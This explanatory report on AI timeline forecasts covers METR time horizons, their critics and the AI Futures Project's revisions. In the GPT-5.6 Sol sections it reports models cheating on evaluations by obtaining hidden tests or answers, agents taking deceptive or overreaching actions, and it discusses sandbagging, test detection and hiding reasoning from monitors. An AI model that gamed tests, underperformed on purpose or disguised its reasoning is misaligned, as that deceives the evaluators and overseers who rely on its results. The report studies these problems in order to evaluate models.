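The AI Futures Project also added Opus 4.6 to its data, and Greenblatt shortened his timeline, mostly in February. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from 15%. A footnote gives a more specific figure of perhaps 26%, almost the same as his estimate at the start of 2025. But the same probability now implies faster progress, because less than three years remain instead of four.

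Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex were better than Greenblatt expected, and so was Opus 4.6. He considered one such surprise normal variation, but not two in a row. He also expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026.

He also drew on his own experiments, in which he set AI agents to work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. After an hour or two of written guidance and some later reminders, the agents appeared to have done 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. Some of the large tasks he had seen AI complete had no solutions on the internet, so memorisation couldn't explain the success.

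These projects were easy and inexpensive to check and needed few new ideas. An agent can write tests for such a project, run them and fix whatever fails, so its mistakes don't accumulate. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on work of this kind was between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had previously expected it to be about four times as long. On ordinary internal tasks at AI companies, he thought the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. If he is right, horizons for different kinds of software work differ by a factor of 40 to 60, more than the 12-fold width of METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

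For that reason he didn't treat the large projects as proof that AI was close to automating research. He gave the same system a machine learning task that people had already optimised well, and it made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. It mostly tweaked existing methods and chose poorly among ideas. Much AI research either requires expensive experiments or depends on judging which ideas to pursue, an ability he thinks is improving more slowly than others.

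METR's trend explains little of Greenblatt's revision. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's first-quarter update calculated that the latest trend in 80% time horizons would reach one month in February 2029, only about six months earlier than the date in Greenblatt's post on GPT-5. Greenblatt's median date for full automation had come forward by about two years.

### Criticisms of the time-horizon method

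Some critics think METR's graph shouldn't change forecasts at all. In January 2026, Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the graph gives almost no indication of whether AI will soon replace much human work, and that people should look for better evidence.

Part of his case is that the tasks are unrealistic. On the messier half of the original tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, a result METR itself published. METR's Thomas Kwa concedes that any task a program can grade can also be used to train models. AI companies train heavily on such tasks, so a benchmark made of them will tend to overstate performance in real jobs, which fits Greenblatt's experience. This is a serious objection to reading a horizon as the length of job that AI can take over, but it doesn't show that the models' improvement is illusory.

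Witkin also worried about leaked answers. He checked most of the task families from METR's main source of tasks and found that nearly a third had public solutions. Almost two thirds posed some risk if families with public tasks but no public solutions are included. METR later reported that about 15% of its enlarged suite was public, and that removing those tasks usually changed a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon changed by more. Because the effect was usually small, leaks probably explain little of the long-run trend.

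His objection to the human times is stronger. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional networks and had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that only the fastest person on each task could fully collect. METR's staff solved some issues from its own code 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. METR now says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, since the people it timed were new to the work. Some of METR's choices have the opposite effect. For example, it ignores failed attempts, and counting them would increase its time estimates.

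If contractors were equally slow on every task, exaggerating task lengths by 5 to 18 times would delay forecasts by 10 to 18 months at the 131-day doubling time, but wouldn't change the doubling time itself. Witkin replies that the exaggeration probably grows with task length, because expertise saves little time on a task that takes seconds. If it rose smoothly from none on the shortest tasks to tenfold on the longest, the 10,000-fold range of METR's task lengths (13.3 doublings) would really be 1,000-fold (10 doublings). The real doubling time would then be a third longer than the measured one, so seven months would become a little over nine.

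But other evidence in Witkin's article suggests that errors in human times could make progress look slower than it is. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the people METR observed spent 25–75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That could make a short task look up to four times as long as the work itself, while adding little to an eight-hour task. The errors could therefore bias the trend either way, and METR has too few timed attempts on long tasks to say which effect is larger.

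Witkin is right that METR's intervals leave out errors in the human times. One reader replied that the graph still contains information, so forecasters should revise their timelines somewhat, and suggested that critics write down specific predictions about how far the results would generalise. Some revision is the better conclusion, because although the errors Witkin describes should make a forecaster less certain about the trend, it is hard to see how they could produce the whole rise from seconds to hours.

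### Equal multiples and unequal steps

METR plots horizons on a scale where every doubling takes up the same distance, and its method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by letting difficulty follow any rising curve, as long as it was the same for every model. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, while elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

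Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than METR's did. The estimates changed most for models from the GPT-4 period with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original intervals. The old and new methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, so this work doesn't resolve the uncertainty about Opus 4.6.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's graph (R² of 0.996). METR's figures may therefore be a better guide to the models' relative ability on its tasks than to how long those tasks take people.

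The risk for forecasters is in tasks longer than 30 hours, which the suite doesn't include. If that range has another stretch where longer tasks are barely harder, horizons would shoot up with little improvement in the models, but if difficulty rises steeply with length, horizons would grow slowly even as models improved. Cotra suspects that many month-long software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, which a team of AI agents could divide up. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. To the extent that it does work, month-long projects would be only slightly harder for AI than week-long ones, and forecasts that assume horizons must double several times to get from one to the other would be too late.

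## GPT-5.6 Sol: a test result that depended on how cheating was counted

In June 2026 METR ran its time-horizon suite on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. The suite still had too few hard tasks, which had made METR's earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

### Three estimates for one model

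OpenAI gave METR access to Sol before its public release. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and test a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated in some runs by obtaining information about a task's hidden tests or expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

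METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways. The last column below shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of human work, if it doubled every four months starting from each estimate in late June 2026.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | October 2027 |
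| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | November 2026 |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given | already reached |

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart. That is about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling, or 32 months at the long-run rate of seven months per doubling. The interval for the 71-hour estimate spans almost ten doublings, and its upper end is nearly six years of full-time human work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol could do.

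The two higher figures are also far longer than the suite's longest tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. The 270-hour figure therefore mostly means that Sol passed almost every task when METR counted cheating as success.

### What each scoring rule assumes

A forecaster wants to know how often Sol would have succeeded if it hadn't been able to cheat. Nobody observed that, so each scoring rule depends on an assumption about it. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks. It succeeds honestly on 20, fails honestly on 40 and cheats on 40.

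| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Assumed result if the 40 runs had been honest |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 20% | none would have succeeded |
| Discarded | 33% | a third would have succeeded, as in the other runs |
| Counted as success | 60% | all would have succeeded |

The model's 50% horizon is longer than these tasks if cheating counts as success and shorter if it doesn't.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much useful work the model does, because a cheated result is useless to someone who wanted the task done. But a model may cheat on a task that it could have completed honestly, and then the rule understates its ability. The 11.3-hour estimate also isn't a firm lower limit. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find cheating, but any that it misses still counts as success.

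Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. It also gives the wrong amount of credit, because a task's length reflects how long people take to do it honestly, not how hard the test is to exploit. If someone could find the flaw in a 20-hour task's test within an hour, a model that exploits it still gets credit for 20 hours. So even a forecaster who finds the cheating impressive shouldn't treat 270 hours as a time horizon.

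Discarding the runs is neutral only if cheating has nothing to do with whether the model would otherwise have failed. METR's other work suggests that the two are related. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents faced with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's study of models inside four AI companies, says that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If Sol cheated mainly where it was about to fail, discarding those runs removes failures and makes the estimate too high. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. That helps explain why the interval is so wide.

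Sol's time horizon without cheating was therefore probably closer to 11 hours than to 270, although the data are insufficient for a precise estimate. Fixing the faults and rerunning the long tasks would test this directly, but a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and a model that is good at finding faults may find new ones.

For its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks, including one on speeding up the training of a small language model. Testers can examine each run more closely with so few tasks, but five are too few to estimate a useful time horizon.

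### GPT-5.4 and the effect on the trend

METR had encountered a milder version of this problem when it added GPT-5.4 to its chart on 10 April 2026. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report, gives the model's horizon as 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours, so the scoring rule determined which model was ahead.

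| Model | Cheating counted as failure | Cheating counted as success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 1.2 doublings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | 4.6 doublings |
| Growth from GPT-5.4 to Sol | 1.0 doubling | 4.4 doublings | |

Smith is right to call the 13-hour figure for GPT-5.4 a benchmark failure and not a gain in capability. But 5.7 hours isn't necessarily the model's true horizon, because GPT-5.4 might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating.

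The gap between the scoring rules grew from one model to the next, and that growth matters more for a timeline than the size of the gap. If the gap had stayed at 1.2 doublings, the choice of rule would have shifted every forecast by only about five months. But if models cheat more with each release, counting cheating as failure can make progress look slower than the growth in what models can do without cheating, while counting it as success makes progress look much faster. Two models from one company are too few to show that this is happening across the industry, but a forecaster who fits a trend through recent horizons needs to know how often each model cheated.

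### What METR relied on instead

METR used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-run trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR therefore didn't believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework.

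The conclusion is plausible. If horizons double every four months, METR's February estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 implies about 26 hours for a leading model in late June. A true horizon of 270 hours would have put Sol more than a year ahead of that trend.

Other tests pointed to an ordinary improvement too. OpenAI had Sol diagnose 41 real bugs from its own research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Sol did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult ones. When OpenAI asked it to develop complete training recipes for small models, it often relied on a narrow set of strategies. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi concluded from OpenAI's results that Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but weaker than Anthropic's Mythos. Sol did beat Mythos on one benchmark, TerminalBench 2.1, by 92% to 88%.

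METR had to rely on OpenAI for part of this evidence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't lead it to change any conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The trend is at least steadier than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about human completion times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the reanalysis dealt with human times, and errors in scoring cheating could still affect the trend's slope.

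A forecaster who relies on the trend can't tell from it whether the trend has ended. If Sol really had been far ahead, METR's suite could have given the same unusable range, and the trend would still have implied about 26 hours. Only the other benchmark scores could have shown the difference. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 5% chance that Sol was a leap beyond the trend. Seeing no sign of a leap in the other scores lowers that chance to about 1% if they would have shown one 80% of the time, or to about 3% if they would have shown one only 40% of the time.

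Those scores may also have the same problem that made the time horizon unreliable. In one of OpenAI's tests of AI research skills, an AI judge gives zero to any run it classifies as cheating, so a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly will look weaker than it is. METR didn't list the scores it used, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters.

Trends in AI have changed before. Epoch AI found strong evidence in three of four measures of capability that progress sped up with reasoning models, and anyone who had relied on the older trend would have underestimated the models that followed. But that change sped up growth without producing a leap of more than a year in a single release. METR's reasoning works reasonably well for ruling out such a leap but badly for detecting a smaller change. If horizons had started doubling every three months after Opus 4.6, the expected horizon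 for late June would have been about 34 hours instead of 26, and Sol's results could not distinguish between the two.

Forecasters should also avoid counting the trend twice. METR used the trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead, so that judgement isn't new evidence that the trend has continued. Any new information came from the other scores. It would also be a mistake to plot Sol at 11.3 hours and conclude that progress has slowed, because that figure depends on the assumption that every cheating run would otherwise have failed.

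### Whether cheating is a sign of ability

Exploiting a fault in a test takes some skill, so a successful exploit is evidence of ability, although not of the ability to do the task. Similar skills are useful in debugging and computer security.

The rate of cheating is much weaker evidence of ability, because it also depends on what the model is inclined to do. OpenAI thinks Sol's behaviour may partly reflect better instruction following and training meant to make it more persistent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples in its cybersecurity tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. If cheating rates tracked ability, Sol should have had the higher rate, because it is the stronger model. METR's page gives no time horizon for GPT-5.5, so the two models can't be compared on that measure.

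In the institute's tests, Sol's cheating was particularly pronounced on one impossible task. Cheating on that task can't show that the model was close to solving it, because no honest solution existed. The same behaviour is harder to interpret on METR's suite, because people have completed many of its tasks.

How cheating affects a timeline depends on the milestone. The definition of the Automated Coder requires that a company prefer AI to its software engineers, which it will do only if it can rely on the AI's work. OpenAI advises users to supervise Sol, particularly on long coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 tasks when OpenAI simulated its employees' coding requests. Supervision takes engineers' time, so the lowest of METR's three estimates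 is the most relevant for this milestone.

However, a model that cheats on tasks it could do honestly may be closer to the milestone than its score suggests, because better instructions or a change in training might fix the cheating sooner than a developer could add a missing ability. METR's data don't show how often Sol cheated on tasks it could have done honestly, so its cheating is a better reason to widen a range of dates than to move the median.

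### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do worse than it could, for example to avoid restrictions on its use. Researchers call this sandbagging. It would make measured time horizons too short, so timelines based on them would be too long. In its February 2026 progress report, METR warned that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations, and said it had improved its automated monitors for deliberate underperformance.

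Evaluators can check for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to fail and seeing whether its score drops. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and Sol's accuracy didn't fall. Evaluators also search the chain of thought for signs that a model has detected a test. Apollo found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. As Transformer points out, Sol may have detected the tests less often, or detected them without writing it down.

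A model that recognises a test can't always work out how to influence the result. In about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test. OpenAI still suggests treating test results much like those from contaminated tests when the model reasons about its grading. Forecasters can't judge the direction of the error as easily as they can with leaked answers, because the model might be trying to score higher or lower.

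Reading the chain of thought works only while models can't easily disguise it. When OpenAI gave Sol instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Sol followed them in only 1.3% of chains about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). That was still about three times GPT-5.5's rate of 0.4%. The UK institute also estimated that Sol's time horizon for maths problems without any written reasoning was 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 for GPT-5.5. A model that can do so little reasoning without writing it down would struggle to sandbag through a long task without leaving some trace.

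Sol's frequent cheating also makes sandbagging a less likely explanation for its low estimate, because cheating raises scores. METR was reassured that the misbehaviour was so open, since this suggested that OpenAI would detect more dangerous tendencies too. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to evade detection. A time horizon from a test with no detected cheating could come from an honest model or from one that hides its cheating better.

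## The AI Futures Project's revisions from April 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures Project built its forecasting model around METR's time horizons and has published its reasons for each revision to its timelines. Readers can use these reasons to separate the effect of new measurements from that of changes in the model and in the forecasters' judgement. The table gives median estimates from two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of when coding will be fully automated.

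| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The superhuman coder is the more demanding milestone. A company reaches it when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. By August 2026, both forecasters' dates for the easier milestone were close to their original dates for the superhuman coder.

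### AI 2027 and its authors' medians

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI companies come close to fully automating coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence about a year later. The title led many readers to think the authors were confident about 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on the scenario began in early 2024, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting, and that the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

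The most likely year (the mode) can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers exaggerated the change in the forecasts when the model was revised in December 2025, because they compared the old mode with a new median. Some also attributed results based on Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

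Two forecasting models accompanied the scenario. The simpler one extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. They gave a 40–45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach each requirement, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours.

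| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The forecasters then added a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast was January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The assumed speedup cut the wait by nearly half, although nobody had measured how much AI was speeding up research.

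The second model started from the date when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added time for AI to gain abilities that RE-Bench doesn't test, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. It gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic, while professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch got 2032 with their own inputs. Lifland's overall forecast was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, both later than their results from either model. AI 2027 lists geopolitics and the wider economy among the factors that the models leave out.

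### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the code. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) mainly criticizes the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date for the superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

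titotal also showed how little METR's data constrained the shape of the curve. Two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the 11 data points about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. Neither was the curve in the forecast, which fitted the past worse than both.

Other faults concerned the link between the evidence and the results. The forecasters fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but their simulation used their own estimates of the saturation date. Lifland said the curve had informed those estimates, though Jurkovic's most likely date was well before the range the curve implied. A widely shared graph of time horizons hadn't come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it wasn't representative.

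Lifland and his colleagues published a full reply in December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They had found a bug in how the simulation estimated AI's help with research. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI was supposed to make research 1.87 times as fast, but the code used 3.06. Fixing this moved the median by nine months. They also made corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Without any news about AI, all these corrections together moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

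The reply answers the nanosecond example well. The forecasters think the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so a model with a horizon of nanoseconds would be on an earlier, slower part of the curve. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time. But the date depends heavily on how quickly doublings shorten. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, 56 months if it is 8% shorter, and 90 months if it is 5% shorter.

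The forecasters' case for superexponential growth is mostly theoretical. They expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which exponential growth can never reach. They also argue that long tasks rely on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. Once an AI can do a 100-year task, it may need few new skills to do a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks requires many separate pieces of knowledge. titotal doubts that this holds for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

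Lifland has since raised his probability of superexponential growth from 45% to about 90%. The theoretical argument supports faster growth at some point, but it doesn't show when that will start. Lifland guesses that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, which are longer than METR's tasks, so even perfectly accurate scores on those tasks would provide little evidence about it. He told AXRP that his belief in eventual superexponential growth wasn't really sensitive to past data.

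titotal thought that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a weakly supported model. The forecasters replied that people have to make decisions that depend on AGI timelines anyway, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". The episode gives them some support, since critics could find a nine-month bug only because the assumptions and code were public. But it also shows that a detailed simulation can make a forecast look better grounded than it is.

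### The December 2025 model

The new model also starts by extending METR's trend to a horizon that would correspond to the Automated Coder. It then slows the trend because computing power and research staff can't keep growing at their recent rates, and speeds it up to account for AI's help with research and any tendency for later doublings to become easier. The model ties doublings to effective compute rather than calendar time, so the dates change if investment slows or research accelerates. After the Automated Coder, the forecasts depend mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

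AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the old and new models using Lifland's settings. The new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model's superexponential forecast and a little over three years later than its exponential one.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
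| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the last item, or 12% of the total, came from measured AI progress, because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Even this may overstate the slowdown, since the comparison left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong 50% horizon. The largest item included the bug and the old model's mistake of ignoring that improvements in AI software get harder to find.

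The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's because the forecasters hadn't fully trusted the old model. Lifland had already pushed his AGI median back to 2033 in July 2025, citing the corrections and evidence that AI could slow developers down. In December he added about a year and a half to the new model's date for the Automated Coder, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar allowance for the first model, and the errors critics found suggest he was right to do so.

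Kokotajlo intuitively expected the Automated Coder in less than five years because agents had improved so much in the previous year, but he mostly deferred to the model. He kept its median and widened the distribution in both directions, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

He also wrote down what would change his mind. He thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace. If the trends continued or accelerated, he would shorten his timeline. Revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would also point to an earlier date, and growth of twofold or less to a later one.

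### What changed in April 2026

The trends continued, and in April Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project listed four main causes:

- The forecasters switched to METR's enlarged task suite.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland).
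- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought the Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Measurements contributed to the first three revisions, but not all of those measurements provided new information about AI. The switch to the enlarged suite shortened the estimated doubling time partly by changing the figures for models that had been out for years. The forecasters had also reanalysed the older data. The new models' results were the newest evidence, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise.

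The fourth cause was Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6, which entered the forecasting model as a number. This is reasonable in principle, because somebody has to judge how useful a model with a given time horizon is. If Opus 4.6 was more useful than he had expected at its measured horizon, he had a reason to lower the requirement. But if it impressed him because its true horizon was longer than METR's estimate, he should have raised the starting point and left the requirement alone. The estimate's wide margin of error makes these two explanations hard to tell apart. Lowering the requirement also risks counting the same success twice, once in the trend and again in the requirement.

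A plain exponential gives a rough idea of how much each change matters. If the best model's 80% horizon was 70 minutes in February 2026, reaching one working year (2,000 hours) would take 10.7 doublings, and requiring three years would add another 1.6.

| Required 80% horizon | 4-month doubling | 4.5-month doubling | 5.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 43 months | 48 months | 59 months |
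| Three working years | 49 months | 55 months | 68 months |

Kokotajlo's two changes reduce the wait from 68 months to 43. The shorter doubling time accounts for roughly two thirds to three quarters of that reduction, depending on which change is applied first, and his impression of Opus 4.6 accounts for the rest. If the 70-minute starting horizon were wrong by a factor of two, the date would move by only four to five and a half months.

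Forty-three months from February 2026 is September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's new median. The full model gives earlier dates because it includes AI's growing help with research and makes each doubling easier than the last. In December, Lifland's median setting was that each doubling would need 8% less progress in effective compute than the one before. Applying the same 8% to calendar time in the simple calculation cuts 43 months to 30, which gives August 2028. The horizon requirement also matters less, because a three-year horizon would then take only two or three months longer to reach than a one-year horizon, instead of six.

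The shape of the curve can affect the forecast more than all the April changes combined. In December, Kokotajlo had tried a plain exponential in the full model with his other inputs fixed, which delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the prediction was 2030. He wasn't sure that the other inputs should stay fixed, because someone who expects exponential growth may also have a different idea of what a time horizon means.

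The forecasters also cited evidence from outside METR's tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. This met the condition that Kokotajlo had set in December for a shorter timeline. Revenue alone can't show how far away the Automated Coder is, but unlike a test score, it doesn't rise when a model memorises answers.

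### Adding uplift and revenue in August 2026

By August the forecasters wanted to rely less on time horizons, partly because they couldn't agree on the horizon that the Automated Coder would need. In December Kokotajlo had wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those horizons are 10.2 doublings apart, which would take 41 months at a four-month doubling time. He had also feared that longer tasks would cost so much that METR would practically give up measuring horizons by 2027, and had said he would rather extrapolate coding uplift if good data existed.

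Thomas Kwa of METR had made a similar case in February. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The model doesn't use time horizons, which Kwa considered too poorly defined to determine how quickly doublings get easier. He assumed that AI could automate 25–50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. If automated tasks take almost no time and people do the rest, automating a fraction f of the work speeds it up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f), so his range implies a speedup of 1.33x to 2x.

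Kwa's median for 99% automation was late 2032. His milestone is more demanding than Kokotajlo's Automated Coder. By the same formula, 99% automation implies a 100-fold speed-up, while Kokotajlo's 20-fold figure corresponds to 95% automation. Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results were fairly robust to simplification. But his inputs came partly from other timelines models and from asking colleagues, so the agreement is weaker support than separate measurements would be.

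Uplift has a clearer target than time horizons do. In the full AI Futures Model, uplift is 32x at the Automated Coder milestone. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20x because AI can finish coding tasks less efficiently than people and still be useful. If uplift minus one doubles every five months, using 20x instead of 32x makes the date less than four months earlier.

The present level of uplift is much less certain. Kokotajlo used 2x, but he treated 1.04x, based on METR's second experiment with developers, as something like a lower bound. The average in an Anthropic staff survey was 4x. His simple calculation puts the Automated Coder 44 months away if uplift starts at 1.04x and 13 months away if it starts at 4x. Replacing time horizons with uplift therefore moves much of the uncertainty from the trend's endpoint to its starting point.

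The growth rate of uplift is uncertain too. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower.

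Kokotajlo argued that exaggeration by staff would affect the growth rate only if it had increased over time. That is true if staff exaggerate the gain above 1 by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate their whole speed by a constant factor, as the developers in METR's first trial did by about 1.5. Dividing both survey results by 1.5 gives 0.83x and 2.7x. The first is a slowdown, so uplift minus one is negative and has no doubling time. A trend that starts so close to 1 is very sensitive to small errors in the early surveys.

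Revenue is easier to measure than uplift but less closely tied to coding ability. The forecasters fit the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index and guess how much revenue it would have when it reached the Automated Coder. A company can earn more without making its AI more capable, for example by raising prices or using more of its computing power to serve customers. It could also have a much better model that it hasn't released. Tuning models to benchmarks can also distort the index, and therefore the forecast.

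Growth rates also change. A simpler calculation in the December post assumed that the leading AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion, would grow 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Tenfold annual growth would bring that forward to 2029, and twofold growth would delay it to 2038. The forecasters acknowledged that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off. In August they assumed that Anthropic's growth would slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

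The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, but it deserves only a little weight because the same people chose the inputs for every method and all three feed into the same model of AI progress. The forecasters also thought they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his own inputs for it.

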